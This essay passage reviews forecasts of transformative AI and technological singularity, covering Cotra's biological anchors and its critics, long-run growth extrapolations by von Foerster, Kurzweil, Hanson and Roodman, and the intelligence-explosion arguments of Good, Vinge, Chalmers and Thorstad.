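Cotra's model did account for growing knowledge by assuming that algorithms improve steadily, but Yudkowsky thought that new ideas don't reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. Her rate implied that methods had become about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 AI system with fifty times the computing power. He did not believe this, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to find ways to train networks more than a few layers deep. He also cited Charles Platt's half-joking law that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, which is close to Cotra's median of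 32 years.

In comments replying to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that forecasters should focus mostly on computation because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort going into AI has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any reasonable amount of hardware would let an old-style chatbot compete with GPT-3.

Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, answered with data from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have helped far more, cutting the cost of winning over a thousandfold. But for chess at the level of 2015, software matters more than hardware, because the old programs basically cannot reach that level however much hardware they get. How fast software seems to improve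 therefore depends on the level of performance used to measure it, which turned out to matter a great deal for Cotra's forecast.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. He argued that if training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, then once somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or a cheaper way. Undiscovered methods could only make the date earlier, so a forecaster doesn't need to know what they are. Karnofsky was also unimpressed by Platt's law, because if AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, the people who predicted "a few decades" in the 1980s and 1990s made fairly good forecasts.

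Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about bounds. He objected that it assumes the brute-force route works at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. But he then had to explain how an estimate that doesn't bound the date could be predictably too late. In his own dialogue he conceded that there was "some justice" to this complaint. He maintained that biological estimates provide very little information about when AGI will arrive, and he thought for separate reasons that Cotra's dates were too late.

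I think Karnofsky's argument is sound if brute force works, but it defends less than the report offered.

Cotra presented 2052 as a median. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the model's results had roughly matched her overall view in 2020. A median that is decades too late is a poor guide to timing, even though an upper bound that late would still be correct.

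Alexander found Yudkowsky's doubts about the anchors and his point about sudden changes of method most persuasive. He compared the report to a Victorian predicting that space travel would arrive in the year when ships grew as big as the Moon, a method that, with a little fudging, he also got to give 2052. Even so, he thought these arguments mostly added uncertainty, because a new method might need more computation than present ones, just as deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) had needed more than Moravec foresaw.

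### Which inputs were wrong

Four years later, Alexander (2026) reviewed how accurate the inputs had been in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on John Crox's 2025 check of an updated version of the model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023. Crox used data and projections from the research group Epoch AI.

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for companies training their systems for longer. Their biggest mistake was about algorithms, whose efficiency they assumed would improve by 30 percent a year, while Epoch's figure was 200 percent. They expected "effective" computation, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

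Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown about AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They found that by 2019 researchers could match its performance with a 44th of the computation, which meant that the computation needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim more directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark like this one. But matching an old network is an easy task, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, as Christiano's chess data had already suggested.

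In the simplified example, dropping her adjustment and using a 16-month halving time brings the date forward only from 2040 to about 2036. Tripling efficiency every year brings it forward to 2030, with the anchor, hardware prices and budgets unchanged.

Crox's correction of Davidson's full model also gives 2030, compared with the original median of 2043. The correction explains only part of the difference from Cotra's forecast, because Davidson had already moved the median ten years earlier by letting AI speed up its own research. Still, Cotra's report had given only about a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031.

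In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, putting their median answers into Cotra's model gives a date of about 2090.

Alexander also thinks recent measurements have ruled out the anchor with an H of seconds, because AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a system can do with Cotra's H, which describes the examples it learns from. Systems that learned much of what they know by predicting the next word can now do these longer tasks, which, if anything, favours short training examples.

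### Who was right

Cotra was right that developers would make progress by spending much more on computation, and that the results would be fairly smooth and measurable. No new approach has replaced deep learning. Contrary to Yudkowsky's suspicion, AI systems have become much more capable than GPT-4, though partly because developers added methods that the original GPT recipe lacked.

If today's forecasts are roughly correct, Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late. He had also said that nobody could graph the growth of knowledge, and the model failed on that point. But he mostly expected a new approach to upset the forecast, and instead researchers improved the existing approach much faster than Cotra had assumed.

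The biology affected the forecast less than either side's arguments suggested. Alexander found that keeping only the brain-sized network with an H of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, and a better figure for the brain would not have made up for the error about algorithms. It is too early to conclude, as a commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* did, that Cotra's error leaves her method valid. Alexander's main evidence for the corrected date is that it agrees with what informed people now expect, and they may be wrong too. The method will pass a real test only if transformative AI arrives around 2030, and even then only with inputs that nobody had in 2020.

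Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in August 2022. She now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year ahead, including a 10 percent chance of near-full automation of AI research. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

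## Predictions drawn from long-run growth curves

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra all had to estimate how much computing a mind needs. Other forecasters skip that step and instead fit a curve to centuries or millennia of growth and extend it. The best-known forecast of this kind was about human population, and its date passed in November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. People can talk to each other and cooperate, and the three researchers guessed that a larger human population would therefore grow faster. If the growth rate rises with a power of the population N, then

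dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

and the solution is a hyperbola. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

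The table compares the formula with dates when the population passed round numbers. Most of the dates come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that it was more accurate than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to diverge from it in about 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

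The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) gives its peak as 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula predicted only 1.7 percent. By 1994 the formula predicted 3 percent, but the actual rate was well below 2 percent. The extra people from the 1960s hid the slowdown for two decades. The predicted date then passed without a collapse, as UA.News reported in *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026).

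Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that the forecast was based on a misunderstanding of where the growth came from. Sanitation, better food and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive, but families had not started having many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survived, parents had fewer. Spears thinks there was never a reason to expect the acceleration to last, and some academics called the forecast absurd at the time.

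Von Foerster's idea that more people produce more innovations is still respected in economics. The next step in his argument, that innovations produce more people, stopped holding. Roodman points out that through most of history better farming led to a larger population at about the same standard of living, whereas in the last century or so it has led to higher living standards and smaller families. A curve fitted to population alone could not have shown that this change was coming, even though it had fit 2,000 years of data well and its predictions had held for three decades.

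### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law covers more than population. He argued in 2001 that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to create the next. Cells took billions of years to evolve, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. The first tools took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few.

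One objection to extrapolating growth curves is that growth stops when resources run out, as it did for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he thought that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, so that the S-curves join into a continuing exponential. His evidence was computing, which had gone through five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

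Five paradigms in one industry are decent evidence that replacements tend to appear, but much weaker evidence that each will improve faster than the last. By Kurzweil's account, the doubling time of computing power per dollar fell from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by 2001. The rough prices for 2009 and 2023 imply a doubling time of about three years again, so growth continued but stopped accelerating.

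Kurzweil also gave the law a simple mathematical form. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = aW
dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. With g = ab, the solution is W = W₀e^(gt), which is exponential growth.

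He then added spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at a rate h. If N starts at 1, then N = e^(ht). Knowledge now accumulates with the total amount of computing done, which is N times V:

dW/dt = bNV = g × e^(ht) × W

So the growth rate of W is g × e^(ht), which itself grows exponentially. Integrating gives

W = W₀ × exp[(g/h)(e^(ht) − 1)]

Kurzweil's assumptions imply double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the growth rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 5 percent a year, it reaches 40 percent after 14 years and 80 percent after 28.

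The equations predict much more acceleration than Kurzweil found in his data. In the curve he fitted to 49 machines, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 in a century. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computing should also have risen 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, or about 1.2 percent a year. It actually rose far more, as computing grew from a handful of census tabulators to a worldwide industry.

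Each improvement probably takes more work than the one before. If V rises with W^p, where p is less than 1, growing expenditure produces only ordinary exponential growth, which looks more like the history of the chip industry.

For a true singularity, p has to be greater than 1. Moravec worked this out in two short notes. With V = W² and machines doing all the research, dW/dt = W², and knowledge that starts at 1 follows 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let people contribute at a steady pace as well and still got infinity in finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any exponent above 1 is enough. For an exponent of 1 + 1/n the solution is

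x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n

which reaches infinity at t = n.

Kurzweil called his assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design that each double performance will quadruple it together. Moravec had begun with the same idea, which makes V an exponential function of W and leads to infinite knowledge at a finite date. The assumption that Kurzweil thought more realistic would therefore have produced the mathematical singularity that he said he was not predicting. Moravec decided that it was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. The result depends on p, which neither man measured.

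### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a century total of 20,460. This method also gives a century of progress in the first 25 years, as Kurzweil said. If the rate is instead treated as rising continuously, the total for the century is about 14,800 years.

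The 25 years in which Kurzweil predicted a century's worth of progress are now over. Nobody can say whether he was right, because progress has no unit. He measured its rate by how often "paradigm shifts" occur, but he also decided which events counted as paradigm shifts.

Kurzweil's choice of milestones is open to the same complaint. Andrew Bartlett, commenting on a blog post about Kurzweil in 2005, recalled a graph that ran from the formation of the solar system through the invention of the wheel to democracy, and called it a parochial view of history. People know recent history in more detail than ancient history, so their lists of important events get denser towards their own time. A careful historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar graph that shot up around 1900.

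In *Singularity review repost*, a review first written in 2005, Quiggin (2012) argued that technological progress outside computing had become very slow. He wrote that haircuts and restaurant meals took as long as they had a century before, that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. These examples are fair, but Quiggin selected them too, so they don't settle whether technological progress is accelerating.

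Measurable trends avoid this problem but tend to level off. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that Kurzweil saw curves like Moore's law everywhere, from economic output to the resolution of brain scans. Even within computing, the forecast depends on which trend is used. A reader of Quiggin noted in 2012 that Intel's processors had reached about 3 gigahertz around 2002. If their speed had kept doubling every two years, they would have been running at 96 gigahertz, but the fastest ran at 3.7. Kurzweil could correctly answer that calculations per dollar kept improving because manufacturers put more processors on each chip. But a forecaster who can switch to whichever measure is still rising will always find acceleration.

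Kurzweil once applied the law to economic growth, which governments measure. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, with the underlying rate continuing to accelerate. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Later reprints of Kurzweil's essay leave out the paragraph containing the growth claim.

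In 2024 Kurzweil replied that official figures miss most of the value of digital products, since many are free. He cited an estimate that social media gives Americans more than $1 trillion of benefits a year. Even if the estimate is right, those benefits equal only about 5 percent of the American economy. Spread over the fifteen years or so in which social media grew, they would add roughly a third of a percentage point to annual growth, far too little to produce a double exponential.

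### World output over thousands of years

Economists who extrapolate growth usually work with economic output, which has a unit of measurement. Estimates of output in the distant past are rough, but most people before about 1800 lived near subsistence, so an estimate of the population gives a fair estimate of output.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) used a series covering two million years, which Hanson took from the economic historian Brad De Long and adjusted for newer estimates of prehistoric population. Hanson saw three periods of exponential growth in it, which he called hunting, farming and industry, rather than the one smooth hyperbola von Foerster had seen. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times faster than in the period before.

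If the pattern holds, another growth mode will follow industry. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced an early version of this analysis, gives the world economy's doubling time as 15 years. A hundredfold speed-up would cut that to about eight weeks. Hanson wrote in 2000 that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

The evidence for Hanson's prediction is weak because he extrapolated from only two transitions between three growth modes. The 1998 announcement had given a doubling time of between one month and four years, and his estimate changed a lot after two more years of work on the same history. The method also doesn't explain what would cause the next mode. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that treating output as a sum of exponentials oddly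 implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago, growing steadily at a scale too small to notice.

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve but allowed for chance. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each a year, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019 (both in 1990 dollars). In his model the growth rate has three parts:

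growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for steady depreciation or appreciation. The exponent B sets how the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, the feedback part is constant, as in exponential growth. If B is above 0, larger economies tend to grow faster. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With the feedback part alone, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by almost half, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

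Roodman hoped that the random shocks in his model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. In the fitted model, however, the chance of avoiding it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. As he acknowledges, these figures account for random events and errors in the fit, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

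Actual growth seems to have departed from Roodman's model in a systematic way. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and all four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. The industrial revolution therefore looks like a break with earlier history, as Hanson argued, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the curve predicts. The gap between predicted and actual growth is widening. On a plain hyperbola ending in 2047 with Roodman's exponent, the annual growth rate is 1/(0.55 × years remaining), or about 9 percent at the end of 2026, roughly three times actual world growth.

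Roodman concluded that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth, though he did not expect infinite output either. In standard growth theory, doubling the workers and the machines doubles output. Doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it, because everyone can use the same idea at once. If output is then used to produce more of all three, growth accelerates. Economists get steady growth from such a model only by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate. Yet American output per person has grown at about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and Roodman knows of no equally simple theory that explains this. In another draft, he found that when growth uses up natural resources, the same feedback can turn an explosion into a collapse. He took the long record as evidence of instability in both directions.

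The demographic change that made von Foerster's formula fail also weakens this loop, because richer societies no longer turn extra output into extra people. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, asked in a 2021 report whether AI could restore it. If machines can do nearly all the work that people do, including research, then extra output can again add workers by paying for more machines. Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30 percent a year, a rate with even odds of being reached by 2043 under Roodman's model. After comparing several families of growth models, he concluded that such growth was plausible within the century if AI became capable enough.

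Davidson's argument is better than a bare extrapolation because he identifies the missing part of the feedback loop. But it depends on AI that can replace people in almost every task. Ten thousand years of output data contain no information about when anyone will build such AI, so a forecaster who uses Roodman's curve to predict when AI will arrive and then uses AI to explain the curve is arguing in a circle.

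### Whether cheap computing speeds up an economy

Even very fast progress in one industry does not necessarily speed up the rest of the economy. John Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, framed this problem in terms of the elasticity of demand for computation, which is roughly the percentage increase in the amount of computing people buy when its price falls by 1 percent.

If the price of computing falls a thousandfold over twenty years and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, people buy about 32 times as much computing but spend only a thirty-second of what they spent before. Computing then adds almost nothing to growth, and the economy grows only as fast as services such as haircuts, where productivity rises slowly. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending on computing rises about 32-fold, so a growing part of the economy improves at the speed of computers. Quiggin gave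 the example of communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades. Around 1990, growth jumped to 70 percent a year for whatever could be digitised. A few years of such growth across the whole economy would upset most economic forecasts, even without a singularity.

Growth stays at its usual rate of about 3 percent only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin called the situation a knife-edge. In 2005 he guessed that the elasticity was slightly above 1. He thought it might stay there if most problems eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal gain in accuracy takes many times more computation than the last. Exponentially cheaper computing would then yield only steady improvement.

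Quiggin objects to Kurzweil's confidence more than to his conclusion. He did not rule out a great acceleration, and he noted that even a small chance of one greatly raises the average forecast. He reissued the review in October 2026 with a more dismissive headline. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away, but says that the old analysis still fits the current debate about AI and growth. The analysis lacks a measurement of the elasticity, which may also change when computers start to do new kinds of work, since demand for a machine that can do a lawyer's job differs from demand for one that stores the lawyer's files.

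William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, tested for signs of an approaching economic singularity in a paper first circulated in 2015. Like Quiggin, he thought the outcome depended on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. If a singularity were approaching, spending should be shifting towards information products as they get cheaper, productivity growth should be rising, and capital's share of income should be growing at the expense of labour's. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that any singularity on that trend was many decades away.

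Nordhaus's tests are the most useful work in this group because anyone can repeat them with new data. However, his own data predate the current generation of AI, and the tests might not reveal a sudden acceleration in advance, because an economy shortly before one could look much like an economy that will never accelerate.

Newer work on productivity gives Kurzweil even less support. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by roughly constant amounts across countries and periods, not by constant percentages. If an index of productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1 percent at first but by only half a percent once it reaches 200. That is slower than exponential growth, let alone double exponential or hyperbolic growth.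 Projecting this pattern forward is also an extrapolation from the past, and it would fail just as von Foerster's did if whatever produces the growth changed.

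## The argument that smarter machines would build smarter machines

Good's 1965 paper argued that once a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can design its own successors. This gives a cause for continued growth, which extending a growth curve does not. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and Good had described the mechanism in 1959.

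### Good's argument

The argument takes up only a few lines. Good spent most of the chapter on how the brain might store memories and meanings, because he thought that nobody could design such a machine without understanding more about the brain, human thought or both. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
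3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can.
4. So once such a machine exists, there will be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The step from 3 to 4 needs explaining. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning is supposed to apply to its successor, and to every machine after that.

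Gizmodo called this "a simple and elegant proof", but Good's definition guarantees only that the first machine designs better than people do, not that the second designs better than the first, or by how much. If the first successor is 10 percent more intelligent than the original, the next gains 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, every machine is smarter than the one that built it, but none is more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original. If every gain is 10 percent, the forty-ninth successor is over 100 times as intelligent as the original. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason to expect constant gains rather than shrinking ones.

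Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition concerns whether people could safely leave inventing to the machine. The intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it, since a disobedient machine could design successors just as well. When the philosopher David Chalmers quoted the passage in *The Singularity* (2010), he left out the condition.

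### What Vinge added

Good wrote only about machines, but three of the four routes that Vinge listed in 1993 involve people. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. Chalmers doubts that improving brains could take an intelligence explosion far, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose its own limits. He expects enhancement to be at best a first stage before machines continue the process.

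Vinge explained why progress would speed up so much by comparing it with the human advance over other animals. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each change in the world. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we do from other animals.

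Hanson explains the human advance differently. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of his exchanges with Yudkowsky from 2008 onwards, he argues that people overtook chimpanzees because language let them pass on knowledge that had previously died with its owner. If so, the large gain came from accumulating knowledge, and a machine that merely thinks faster would not repeat it. However, machines can copy what one of them has learned to all the others much faster than people can teach each other, so Hanson's account still leaves reason to expect a large change.

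Vinge, too, doubted that speed was enough, though he thought a dog's mind run at high speed might achieve more if someone cleverly rewired it first. Speed alone does support a separate argument, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Yudkowsky's 1996 version assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. If the designers are programs running on the latest computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity after four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Physics rules out an infinite explosion of either kind. A speed explosion that stopped early would still let machines with ordinary human abilities do a century of thinking in a year, but they might get no better at the kind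 of thinking needed for the next design.

Vinge also described what we should expect to see if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, most participants expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority thought that a single neuron might compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, or if critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right about the limits of machines, Vinge expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Progress would end, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

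Part of this came true, since processors' clock speeds stalled at about that time. But the cause was heat, not a failure to automate design, and engineers went on automating more of chip layout. The levelling off that Vinge would have counted as evidence against his prediction has therefore not happened, or at least not for the reason he gave.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers restated the argument in steps so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

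1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010, he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving by 2100.

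Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. The definition has to be this narrow because his conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater.

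Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Someone who thinks that the mind depends on a nonphysical process, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, can reject these arguments. But Chalmers only needs a system to behave intelligently, so objections that machines can't be conscious or understand anything don't refute the premise.

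The second premise depends on whether the method people first use to build AI can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers observed, getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limit, because making an accurate copy more accurate does not make it smarter. Machine learning can produce smarter systems if researchers improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. AI has advanced mainly through machine learning, which makes the premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

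The gap in Good's argument is in the third premise. Chalmers fills it with the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He then sensibly weakens the thesis, requiring it to hold only for one type of system and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

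His evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at designing computers. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. And if Turing could do what almost nobody else could, it is odd to call his advantage in design small. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis possible but almost without support.

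### Intelligence without a single scale

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is one quantity that can be compared across people, let alone between people and machines. Good's definition partly avoids this problem, because a machine that outperforms every person at every intellectual task is more intelligent on any scale. But the argument also requires each later machine to be more intelligent than the one before it, and the definition only compares machines with people.

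Chalmers replies by restating the argument without the word "intelligence." He supposes that, for some ability, systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. Programming is a plausible candidate. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, programming ability will explode unless something prevents it. Other abilities will increase with it only to the extent that they are correlated with it. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, although he notes that a great programmer might be able to create happy systems without being happy.

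This reply works, but it narrows the prediction. Someone who accepts it has reason to expect machines that are extraordinarily good at programming, but still needs separate evidence about whether they could cure diseases, negotiate or wage war.

Choosing a scale is harder than choosing an ability. If four machines, each built by the one before, score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on a test, each score is double the last. On a logarithmic scale, the scores are 2, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, and each gain is a smaller percentage than the one before. Whether these machines satisfy the proportionality thesis therefore depends on the scale. Chalmers acknowledged this and answered that the scale must match our intuitive idea of intelligence, but that gives little guidance for machines far beyond anything we have intuitions about.

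Thorstad's own evidence runs into the same difficulty. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponentially more computation brought only linear gains in performance. But the Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so when the rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Weather prediction is better evidence for him. Still, none of these scores measures how much faster a better system gets AI research done, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

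### Harder problems and slow experiments

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones left are deeper and more wary. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and manufacturers kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem. Even a small decline in productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would slow the process a great deal.

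In 2008, Yudkowsky answered that natural selection pushed on our ancestors with roughly constant force and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. Hanson doubted that the force was constant, since evolution may have become more efficient as it built up a stock of reusable parts. Nobody has a good measure of the force or the efficiency, so the example does little to resolve the disagreement.

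A better reply starts from Thorstad's own figures for semiconductors. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only a little over four doublings. Research got much harder, but chips improved far more than the effort grew. The industry had to add that effort by hiring people and raising money. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice the transistors had meant even a third more research, the supply of research would have grown faster than the difficulty. Pharmaceutical research has no such feedback loop, because new drugs don't discover other drugs.

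This shows that ideas can get steadily harder to find without stopping an intelligence explosion, though it doesn't show that AI research would behave like semiconductor research. Whether one happens depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability to deal with it, and that may change along the way.

Machines that think quickly would still have to wait for factories to be built, mines to open, and some experiments that cannot be rushed. Thorstad uses arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to show that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process goes at most ten times faster.

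Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but his arithmetic shows only that it would limit the speed of research. If a tenth of the work could not be sped up, research could still run at up to ten times its usual speed, completing as much as a decade's work every year. Fast researchers could also work on shortening the slow tenth. Much AI research consists of experiments on computers, which need processing time but no laboratory. More processing time eventually requires more chips, and more factories to make them. This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion could happen over a weekend, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that takes years.

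The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them for long. Chalmers agrees that physical limits will eventually stop any growth in intelligence, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution, which produced human beings only recently, had already come close to those limits.

### One machine or many firms

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for months about whether a single AI could become far more powerful than everyone else. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for their book, reports that Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance, and Yudkowsky a more than 10 percent chance, that one hand-built AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.

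Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that tells investors it has found a set of tools for improving tools. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade anyone that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why a self-improving AI should be more plausible.

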